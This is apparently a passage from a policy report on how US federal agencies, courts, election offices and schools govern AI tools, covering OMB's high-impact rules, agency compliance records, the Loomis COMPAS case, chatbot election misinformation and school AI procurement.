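The memo's safeguards apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety. OMB lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding who gets federal benefits, screening applicants for federal jobs and, in law enforcement, making decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

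The memo covers even the simplest AI systems, but it doesn't treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI. It would therefore cover a small statistical model that predicts fraud but not Australia's Robodebt scheme, which caused harm using simple division.

Under the words "a principal basis", whether a use of AI is high-impact depends on how much officials rely on the output as well as what they use it for. A summary of a benefits claim is high-impact if officials decide mostly on the strength of it, and may not be if they read the whole file themselves. OMB allows an agency to class a use as high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. But the agency judges how far its own staff rely on the tool, and it has less work to do if it finds that they rely on it little. OMB's procurement memo, issued the same day, describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a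 decision, which is narrower because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis.

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105 percent from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the growth at nearly 70 percent, which implies a higher total for 2024. Some of the growth comes only from fuller reporting. NASA's list went from 18 uses to 425, largely because it began to include research projects.

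About 12 percent of the uses, or roughly 430, were high-impact. Agencies had to presume that another 110 were high-impact but decided they were not, which excused about one in five of the roughly 540 uses that might have needed the safeguards. Many said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

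In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, encouraged agencies to use the exception. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM advised them that AI that evaluates job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and reasoning before adopting the result. OPM argues that the official's review then provides the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. A tool that summarizes candidates and recommends some of them will strongly influence who gets the job, and agencies could now use it without the safeguards.

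OPM's argument depends on the quality of the review. If one official has eight hours to review 400 applications summarized by a tool, each application gets 72 seconds, hardly enough time to read the summary. Will (2026) reported in October, in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, that an IT official at the Agriculture Department had called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. The lawyer Arthur Sidney argues in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise or time to challenge the system, and that what matters is whether somebody has the power to stop it.

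### What an agency must do

If the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) bought a tool to read disability claims and recommend whether to pay them, M-25-21 would require the VA to test the tool under realistic conditions before using it. The VA would still have to do so if the vendor kept the model secret, since it could run claims through the tool and examine the results.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) disclosed that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" behind the app. The disclosure leaves unclear whether ICE tested the app as a whole.

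The VA would also have to write an impact assessment that compares the tool with how staff already handle claims, explains why the data and the model's capability suit the job, and describes the likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the VA who did not help develop the tool would review the assessment, and a named official would sign to accept the risk.

Once the tool was in use, the VA would have to monitor it, train the staff who work with it and keep people in charge of it. Veterans would get a prompt human review and a chance to appeal, and veterans and staff could both submit comments. The VA would have to offer the appeal only "when appropriate". OMB sets no maximum error rate, so the official who signs decides how many wrong refusals are too many.

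M-25-21 deals with updates better than the EU act does. The impact assessment must include a procedure for reassessing the tool after a significant modification, which OMB defines to include an update that changes the tool's performance so much that earlier tests would be misleading. Replacing the model behind the claims tool with a much more capable one from the vendor could qualify. The VA would decide for itself whether the update was significant, and if it was, the VA would repeat the same practices but would not have to add stricter ones.

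An agency's chief AI officer can also waive some of the practices after finding that following them would increase the overall risk or unacceptably disrupt critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, short pilot programs are exempt from some of the practices if the officer certifies them.

The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and the practices don't apply to intelligence agencies. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that the president had told those agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect the most advanced models from foreign adversaries.

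### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place for every high-impact use or stop using the tool. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
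| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, though its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
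| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Had published no update |

Reclassifying a tool can be justified. The two tools the Department of Energy reclassified, for example, were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant. But an agency can clear its list of non-compliant uses by reclassifying them instead of adding safeguards, and the public often can't tell whether the change was justified.

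DHS published its update in late July, almost four months after it was due. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department has more than 50 high-impact uses. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading a tool that checks travelers' identity, and it deleted the safeguard entries it had already filled in. ICE relabeled its license plate reader as a pilot, although the reader had been in operation since September 2025. Pilots can be exempt from the practices. The update also showed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

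The inventory also recorded some changes in the other direction. The Transportation Security Administration raised one screening tool to high-impact. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", a tool similar to a bail score that since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while their cases continued. DHS did not explain the retirement. The duty to add safeguards may have prompted it, or the tool may not have worked.

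Agencies have hardly used waivers. In autumn 2025 FedScoop found about 20 of the compliance plans that M-25-21 required. All but three dealt with waivers, and none stated that the agency had approved one (*Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, 2025). In April 2026 FedScoop found one waiver, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy had not classed as high-impact. Agencies probably have little need for waivers because deciding that a use isn't high-impact removes all the safeguards at once and needs no annual renewal.

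### Terms in the contract

An agency can test a tool properly only if the vendor lets it, so OMB's 2025 procurement memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, sets out what agencies should put in their contracts. If the VA bought the claims tool, the contract would have to ensure compliance with M-25-21 and allow the VA to evaluate the tool regularly, for example every quarter. The VA would have to run its evaluations on data that resembled real claims, and it should keep those data from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the product to the test.

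Together, the two memos in effect require agencies to validate AI systems in the settings where they use them. They also use the government's buying power to shift some of that work to suppliers. A large department can insist on such contract terms more easily than a rural county can.

OMB is less firm about updates, asking agencies only to "consider" requiring notice of new AI features. It encourages but doesn't require agencies to make a new version meet performance standards before its release, or to have the vendor go back to the old one. M-25-22 also doesn't cover common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. An official who summarizes a claim with a word processor's writing assistant might therefore be using AI that the agency never tested.

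In December 2025, OMB added further terms in its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which applies to any large language model an agency buys, whatever its use. The vendor must commit to truthful and ideologically neutral output, and the agency must ask for documents such as the acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's risks and test scores. The principles include acknowledging uncertainty, which matters for models that guess, but OMB sets no minimum test score. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

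The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has written its own AI contract clause. An early draft gave the government a license to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version moved away from this. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final rules would take effect on October 19.

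These records may not survive long enough to help someone who challenges a decision. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record that the agency must preserve. A prompt or draft is more likely to count as a record if the agency relied on it in a decision, but even then the agency may be able to destroy it once a later record replaces it.

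### Approval by Congress

OMB can rewrite its memos whenever the White House wants, and the agencies bound by them decide which of their own tools are covered. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe argues for a check from outside the executive branch, under which Congress should have to approve AI systems before agencies use them in the functions most open to abuse.

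AI might replace soldiers and civil servants, who limit what a president can do because they have their own values, fear prosecution and can refuse illegal orders. A company could build an AI system that always obeys, and one system could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. The Senate confirms department heads because they hold so much power. If a few AI systems came to do most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

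O'Keefe accepts that Congress should also write general rules, including one that government AI must follow the law. But legislators can't foresee every situation, and a capable system may be good at finding gaps in the rules. Judging a particular system is easier than defining good conduct for all of them.

Congress would name a set of "Protected Use Cases", for which O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, domestic military deployments and prosecutions. A statute would ban AI from those uses unless Congress had authorized it. To get an exception, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, who could operate it and what changes the agency could make later. Congress would negotiate changes and vote on an ordinary bill covering that deployment. Federal employees who deliberately broke the ban, and vendors who deliberately helped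 them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

The trigger depends mostly on how AI is used, but partly on what it can do. O'Keefe would have Congress approve "narrow" AI systems in advance, because they are unlikely to replace civil servants on a destabilizing scale. A general-purpose system that can do most of an investigator's job would need its own approval. Few other proposals come as close to increasing a government body's duties as its tools become more capable, although O'Keefe doesn't say how to draw the line between narrow and general-purpose systems. Advance approval would also cover tools like the Hurricane Score, which did one narrow task but could seriously affect whether ICE detained someone.

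Agencies would also need permission to develop and test systems, since otherwise they would have nothing to submit. O'Keefe expects that careful drafting can stop them from using this permission as a loophole. But ICE returned a license plate reader to "pilot" status after months of operation, which suggests that the drafting would have to be very careful.

O'Keefe considers the weakness of Congress the most serious objection. Congress is unpopular, gridlocked and short of technical knowledge, so it might block useful systems for partisan reasons or fail to vote on them. O'Keefe answers that letting the executive transform itself without much closer oversight would be worse, and that Congress has controlled details before. Early Congresses set the number of troops and even their daily rations. A new congressional office, with separate staff for each party and some shared experts, would examine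 the proposals.

This would help with expertise but not with gridlock. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority could keep a good system out of use for years. Systems also change quickly, and if Congress allowed too few modifications in advance, agencies would have to keep using old models while waiting for another vote. The delay does the least harm where the power is most dangerous, so the proposal is more convincing for a system that looks for suspects across every federal database than for one that sorts evidence in a fraud case.

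### COMPAS and the written warning

None of this applies to the courts, which have also used prediction software. In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from the prediction software COMPAS that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

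COMPAS's maker treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the software had produced it, and that the score was based on how groups behave rather than on him as an individual. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. The court reasoned that he could check the answers that went into the score against his own record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

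The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They can't use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely serve the sentence in the community. Judges must also explain what else supports the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the maker keeps the method secret;
- the scores rely on group data and can't identify a particular person as high-risk;
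- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies suggest that it rates minority offenders as riskier than it should;
- its makers designed it to help corrections officials after sentencing.

Requiring a warning places a duty on the institution, but a judge who reads the warning learns only that the score may be wrong, not how often or in which direction. The judge may also find it hard to ignore the words "high risk". The court allowed the tool into courtrooms before anyone had tested it on local cases, though it could have made testing a condition.

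Later research suggested that the testing was important. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was about 65 percent accurate at predicting whether defendants in a Florida county would reoffend. People without legal training who read a short description of each defendant did about as well, and so did a formula using only age and number of past convictions. COMPAS was never a very capable tool, so a capability trigger would not have covered it.

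### Judges and chatbots

Judges and their staff now also have general-purpose tools that can write a whole opinion. In a Northwestern University survey published in 2026, about 60 percent of the 112 federal judges who replied used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22 percent used one daily or weekly. The researchers had contacted 502 judges, and those who use AI may have been more willing to answer. State courts seemed to use AI less. In a 2025 survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, 17 percent of respondents said their courts used generative AI, meaning tools that produce text or images.

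Two federal judges had to withdraw or replace rulings in July 2025. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misstated case outcomes. Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programs in schools. The original order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law.

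Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges to explain and published their letters in October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission and against office policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. In both cases the draft went out before the usual checks. Neals then put the policy in writing, and Wingate added a second reviewer and began attaching printed copies of the cited cases to final drafts.

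The lawyers in these cases had the time and skill to read the rulings closely. A defendant in a five-minute bail hearing may never see the summary the judge relied on, so similar errors could go unnoticed there. Neals' experience also shows the limits of a ban, since one already existed but nobody had checked that the intern was obeying it.

The Administrative Office of the US Courts, which handles administration for the federal courts, issued interim guidance on AI on July 31, 2025. It allows judges and staff to use AI but cautions them against delegating decisions to it. They should check everything the AI produces, consider whether to disclose its use and take special care with new legal questions. Each court should decide which tasks AI may do. Most of the guidance is advice, and it does not require testing a tool on past cases or measuring how often staff catch its errors.

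In July 2025, California's Judicial Council adopted Rule of Court 10.430, which required every state court to ban generative AI or adopt a policy on it by December 15. The policy must forbid staff to enter confidential information into public AI systems, require them to take reasonable steps to correct false output, and prohibit unlawful discrimination. It must also require the court to disclose when a work it gives the public was generated entirely by AI.

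The rule covers staff in all their work, but judges only outside their role of deciding cases. The council wrote a separate standard for that role, Standard 10.80, which says what judges "should" do. If the county court with the bail tool were in California, the clerk who prepared the summary would have to take steps to check it, while the judge who relied on it would receive only advice. Both texts apply only to generative AI, so they don't cover a COMPAS score, even though it may do more to keep someone in jail than a badly drafted letter.

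### Machine output as evidence

A different rule would govern AI output that lawyers present as evidence. US federal courts admit an expert's opinion under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 only if it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods applied reliably. A party could avoid this test by submitting a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would require that output to pass the same test, with an exception for the output of simple scientific instruments.

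The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not law. It needs approval from several committees and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it, so it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

Rule 707 would help in a trial where, for example, a prosecutor offered a software estimate of a car's speed from a blurred video. It would do little for a defendant in a bail hearing, because most of the federal rules of evidence don't apply to bail or sentencing. It also wouldn't cover a tool the court uses to prepare its own work, because neither side offers that output as evidence.

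### Who can bind a court

Judges are independent so that nobody can punish them for a ruling, and a safety duty must not undermine that independence. A legislature that told judges to follow a tool's recommendation, or to ignore it in a particular case, would interfere with the ruling. A requirement to test the tool beforehand interferes much less, because it leaves the judge free to decide.

Courts can impose such duties themselves. A higher court can do so in a ruling, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *Loomis*, and rule-making bodies can do so in advance, as in California. In the federal system, each circuit has a judicial council whose orders the circuit's judges must by law carry out. But all these bodies consist largely of judges, who may be reluctant to restrict how their colleagues work.

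Legislatures have also regulated the tools and the offices that run them. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection, gives defendants the calculations behind their own scores, and bars the maker from withholding them as trade secrets. Under this law, Loomis would have received most of what he asked for. California's SB 36, passed the same year, requires local agencies that prepare pretrial risk scores for judges to validate the tool at least every three years, including for bias by race and gender. The duty falls on the agency, so the judge can still release or detain anyone.

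SB 36 comes closest to the institution-side duty that a bail court would need, because it is law and requires real testing. But it requires that testing only once every three years, even if the vendor changes the model several times in between.

None of these court rules becomes stricter when a tool reaches a certain level of capability. The rule in *Loomis* comes closest to adjusting, because the Wisconsin court wanted its warnings revised as new evidence about COMPAS appeared. A local study would justify removing a warning if its results were favorable or adding one if they were not, but the court did not require anyone to do such a study.

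## Election offices and schools

California's Judicial Council could write one AI rule for every state court, but thousands of small local bodies run US elections and public schools. A duty designed for a federal department could fall on a town clerk who also has other duties.

### Ten thousand election offices

More than 10,000 counties, towns and other local units run US elections, according to *The Elections Workforce* by the Elections & Voting Information Center, a research group at Reed College. The center found in 2023 that about a third of election offices had no full-time staff, more than half had at most one full-time employee, and 90 percent had five or fewer. By contrast, 84 percent of the largest jurisdictions have more than 50 staff, according to the center's *Workload and Staffing*.

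The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that supports state and local election officials, reports a lower number of jurisdictions, 6,461, in its *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026). The number is probably lower because some states report by county even where towns run the polls.

Few of these offices could evaluate software. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Strengthening the Election Workforce* (2026) reports that offices struggle to find people who can analyze data or work with election software. Local officials earn about $50,000 a year on average, and turnover reached 40.9 percent in 2024. An office that trains its only clerk to test a tool may have to train a replacement after the next election.

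Small offices also have less need for the riskiest tools. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most Election Jurisdictions Have Small Populations* (2013) reported that two-thirds of jurisdictions had fewer than 5,000 registered voters. An office with 5,000 voters might receive 1,000 mail ballots. One person spending a minute on each could check all the signatures in about 17 hours, without signature-matching software that the office would have to test.

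### What election officials use AI for

In early 2026, 16 percent of local election officials surveyed by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, said they used AI in their work, twice the 2025 share (*Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support*, 2026). They mostly used it for routine work such as social media posts, press releases and graphics. Forty-six percent wanted government guidance on AI and 19 percent did not.

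In the slides for the same survey, the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026), 19 percent of officials said they had heard from AI vendors. The center invited 8,760 officials and 834 replied. It weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size, but officials with strong views may still have been more likely to respond.

The 16 percent figure may also leave out older software. *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025) reports that many offices already use AI to compare signatures or find duplicate registrations. An official who has run such a system for years may not think of it as AI.

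The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026) collects examples from offices that used AI to draft posts, schedule poll workers, forecast turnout, transcribe meetings and prepare training materials. The EAC recommends that a person review every output, that staff keep personal information out of prompts, and that offices disclose AI use in material for voters. It advises against starting with legal decisions or mission-critical work. A one-person office can follow nearly all of this advice, but the same person will write the prompt and review the result.

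In one of the examples, an election office used a simple form of local validation. Before forecasting turnout with an AI, it had the AI predict turnout in past elections, where officials already knew the answer. An office could test a voter chatbot the same way, by asking it 50 questions that people phoned in last year.

The scheduling example fits the EAC's own rules less well. Staff gave the AI a spreadsheet of poll workers' skills, preferences and constraints, which can include who refuses to work with whom. The spreadsheet contains personal information unless the office first replaces the names with numbers.

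The guide is voluntary. AGORA's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* summarizes a federal bill that would have required the EAC to publish guidelines, also voluntary. According to Panditharatne and colleagues, the bill cleared a Senate committee in 2024 but never reached the floor.

### Signature matching

About 46.8 million Americans voted by mail in 2024. Many states require election offices to compare the signature on the envelope with one on file. Software can make the first comparison, accepting close matches and passing the rest to staff. Panditharatne and colleagues report that the software's accuracy varies widely. They also cite studies showing a higher risk of rejection for some voters, including nonwhite, disabled and elderly people and young people voting by mail for the first time.

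Human review seems to matter a great deal when election offices use software to check ballot signatures. In California counties without human review, signature software raised the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, or 74 percent, according to a 2020 Stanford study described in VentureBeat's *Automatic signature verification software threatens to disenfranchise U.S. voters*. That implies a rise from about 2.3 to 4 percent, or 340 more rejections in a county with 20,000 mail ballots. The counties may have differed in other ways, so the software might not explain the whole increase.

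Some states have binding rules on rejecting a voter's signature. In Colorado, one Democrat and one Republican must both agree before a county rejects a signature, The Colorado Sun reports. California lets counties use signature software, but only election officials can reject a signature, and they must agree that the signatures differ in obvious ways. These rules apply however capable the software is, and they also protect voters from careless officials who misread signatures.

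Arizona's legislature instead passed a 2023 bill that would have banned AI from election machines, early-ballot processing and the checking of voters' affidavits, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it.

A two-party team can work without technical staff, but it sees only the signatures that the software flags as doubtful. If the software accepts a forged signature, nobody reviews it. An office could have the team check a random sample of accepted envelopes.

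A small office could not tell on its own whether the software treats some groups worse than others. If it receives 1,000 mail ballots and the software flags 2 percent, it has 20 cases to study, far too few to compare voters by age or disability. Several counties would have to pool their results.

### Voter rolls

Election offices removed 21.3 million people from the rolls in the period covered by the 2024 figures, and most such removals follow from deaths, moves and other ordinary changes. Offices often find these changes by matching their lists against other records, but a match on name and birth date can easily mistake two people for one. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel et al., 2020) studied a proposal to cancel the older of two registrations that share a name and birth date, a far simpler method than AI. The paper estimated that the proposal could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every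 double vote it prevented.

Federal law already limits the damage from mistaken removals from the voter rolls. In most states, the National Voter Registration Act bars systematic removal programs in the last 90 days before a federal election. If officials think a voter has moved away, they generally have to send a notice and wait through two federal general elections before removing someone who neither replies nor votes. These rules apply whether the suggested removal came from a clerk, a spreadsheet or an AI system.

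Newer state laws may lead to more matching. The Brennan Center describes a Florida law that will require officials to compare voter registrations with motor vehicle records starting in 2027. A Kentucky law allows federal agencies to flag suspected noncitizens on the state's voter list and doesn't require state officials to verify the flags.

Panditharatne and colleagues want a person to review every removal that AI suggests and independent auditors to test the systems regularly. They would not let vendors or election offices certify the tools, because vendors have misled officials about reliability and offices lack the expertise to judge it. Federal officials would then publish a list of suitable and unsuitable tools. An office with one employee could use the list, though it would still have to check the quality of its own records.

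Panditharatne and colleagues also raise a danger that doesn't depend on whether the office uses AI. Some states let private citizens challenge other people's registrations, and a program could file thousands of challenges. If a clerk needed 20 minutes for each of 3,000 challenges, the work would take 25 forty-hour weeks. Panditharatne and colleagues recommend that states ban automated filing and accept only challenges based on firsthand knowledge, changes that only a legislature can make.

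The table sets out how an office might divide the work for the four main uses.

| Use | What the office can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting notices | Check every date, place and legal requirement against the official source | Very little |
| Answering voters | Test the chatbot on known questions, show a phone number, and switch it off if it fails | Warning of updates, and testing in languages that nobody in the office speaks |
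| Matching signatures | Leave rejections to a two-party team, notify the voter, and recheck a sample of accepted envelopes | Error rates by age, disability and ethnicity |
| Checking voter rolls | Treat a match as a lead, write to the voter, and offer a provisional ballot | Checks on state and federal databases and on the matching method |

Paper gives elections a fallback that most institutions lack, because people can count it if a counting machine fails. More than 98 percent of jurisdictions used voting equipment that marks a paper ballot or an auditable paper record, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025). But paper records can't help someone who stayed at home because a chatbot gave the wrong date, and a provisional ballot helps only a voter who turns up.

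The European Commission's guidance leaves an election authority's neutral information chatbot outside the high-risk rules, whereas Panditharatne and colleagues would require audits of such tools. Audits seem more proportionate to the harm, since a wrong closing time can keep someone from voting. A small office could begin with the 50-question test while waiting for an auditor.

### Voters who ask a chatbot directly

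Many voters can ask a chatbot about an election even if their election office hasn't deployed one. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, asked them about 63 close races, and had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

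In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9 percent of all the answers could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers a third of the time, Microsoft's Copilot a quarter of the time and ChatGPT a tenth of the time. As NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

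*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a separate study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. This standard is broader than counting only wrong answers, because an answer can be incomplete without being wrong.

Election offices would not have caught these errors under any duty, because they had no part in the conversations. A person who asks ChatGPT where to vote is dealing with OpenAI, which trained the model, built the product and runs it. The election office learns of a wrong answer only if the voter complains.

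Some chatbot errors about voting come from ambiguous questions. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, gives the example of a voter who asks about Harrison County without naming the state. He says seven other states have a Harrison County. The chatbot company could have its product ask which state the voter means, but a county can't make that change.

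Election offices can improve the information that chatbots find. Gardner reports that the chatbots tested failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish and 14 percent of the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15 percent of the citations led to a page in Spanish. A county could publish a clear, dated page in Spanish, but it couldn't make a chatbot use the page. The duty to test voting answers before an election therefore has to rest with the company that provides the chatbot.

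### School districts and their policies

The United States has about 13,000 regular public school districts, and roughly half of them have fewer than 1,000 students, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. The Consortium for School Networking, an association of school technology leaders, found in 2023 that two-thirds of districts had no full-time employee dedicated to network security. A district without a security specialist probably has no one who can test an AI tutor.

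AI has nevertheless spread much faster in schools than in election offices. The research organization RAND reported in *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025) that 54 percent of students and 53 percent of English, math and science teachers used AI for school in 2025, both up more than 15 percentage points in one or two years. RAND's *More Students Use AI for Homework, and More Believe It Harms Critical Thinking* (2026) found that the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48 percent in May 2025 to 62 percent that December.

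In *Hand in Hand* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, found that 85 percent of teachers and 86 percent of students used AI during the 2024–25 school year. RAND's figures are lower, probably because it asked only about use for school.

Training and rules on AI have lagged behind its use. RAND found that 48 percent of districts had trained teachers on AI by fall 2024, up from 23 percent a year earlier. The share was 67 percent among low-poverty districts and 39 percent among high-poverty ones. In 2025, 45 percent of principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI. More than 80 percent of students said that no teacher had explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork.

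Ohio's 2025 budget law, House Bill 96, required the state education department to write a model AI policy and every public school district to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026. Districts could use the state's model, so small districts did not have to draft their own. Tennessee passed a similar requirement in 2024.

Ohio's duty to adopt a policy applies to every district, regardless of what its tools do or how it uses them. The duty might lead a school board to decide who may approve a new product, or what students must disclose about their homework. But a board could also adopt the state's text without changing anything in its schools. Writing a policy doesn't involve testing a tool, and it doesn't by itself give vendors a reason to improve their products.

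### England's standards for suppliers

England's Department for Education put most of the work on the companies that sell to schools. It published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and expanded them a year later as *Generative AI: product safety standards*. The standards are guidance, not legislation.

Suppliers should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, alert school staff when a student seeks such content, and resist attempts to get around the safeguards. They should test products with a realistic range of users and test new versions before release. The 2026 revision added standards on students' mental health, manipulation, and the risk that students rely on the product instead of thinking for themselves. Some of these standards depend on another company, such as the model's developer, and the supplier that deals with the school has to make sure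 that company has met them.

A head teacher therefore doesn't need to understand the model and can ask one company for evidence on everything. The arrangement also handles silent updates better than Ohio's, since retesting is the supplier's job. But the school mostly has to take the supplier's word, because a teacher who tries 50 conversations has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000.

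Schools in England keep the duties that only they can carry out, such as supervising students and running suitable filters and monitoring on their own systems.

A school can test some tools with material it already has. Before using software marketed as detecting AI-written essays, it could run the software on essays students wrote before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Any essay the software flags is a false positive. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors flagged, on average, 61 percent of essays by non-native speakers taking an English test. The detectors have changed since then, but a school could repeat the experiment in an afternoon. Whatever the result, the school could forbid teachers to punish a student based on a detector's output alone and let the student explain the work in person.

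EU and Colorado law treat some educational decisions as serious enough to require special duties. The safeguards for those decisions take little technical skill: a teacher can give the final grade, an admissions officer can read the file, and the school can tell families what the tool does. But a small school can't examine how an AI tutor handles thousands of private conversations, follow student data through a vendor's servers, or supervise the chatbot a student uses at home.

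### Los Angeles and "Ed"

A large school district can still make a bad purchase. In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the country, introduced a chatbot called Ed, designed to give students and parents information such as grades and attendance and suggest what to work on next. A start-up called AllHere built it under a contract worth up to $6 million over five years.

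About three months later AllHere furloughed most of its staff and its chief executive left. The district, which had paid about $3 million, switched off the chatbot. In July 2024 the education news site The 74 reported a former AllHere engineer's allegations that the chatbot had put students' personal information into prompts that didn't need it, shared it with other companies and processed some of it overseas. In November federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million by greatly exaggerating the company's revenue and falsely listing New York City's schools as a customer.

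Testing Ed on 300 sample questions, a form of local validation that would suit a bail tool, would probably have missed these problems, which lay in the supplier's finances and, if the engineer was right, its handling of data. The district could have asked for audited accounts, called AllHere's other customers and paid in stages as the company delivered working features. It could also have required a record of the data sent with each prompt and had its own security staff check a sample against the contract.

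A district with 800 students could call another of a chatbot vendor's customers, but it would struggle to obtain the vendor's financial accounts or inspect the chatbot's prompts. A state education department could make those checks once and share the results with every district. The district could still collect only the data the chatbot needs and keep grades and attendance in a separate system that works without it. If the vendor failed, parents could get the same information from the school office.

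## How medicine divides the duty between product approval and hospitals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, reviews software that reads heart scans before the manufacturer can sell it. A hospital that buys the software then answers for how its staff use it. A school district that buys a chatbot has no such review to rely on, so it has to judge the product itself or trust the seller. However, the FDA's review is much stricter than the rules on hospitals, and much hospital AI never goes through it.

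### Clearance for a stated use

The FDA generally treats software as a medical device if the manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The manufacturer states the device's purpose and intended patients, and the FDA judges the evidence for that use. For most devices that need a review, the manufacturer only has to show that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, a route called 510(k). New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through a review called De Novo. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. A hospital therefore can't assume that a device cleared through 510(k) has been tested in a clinical trial.

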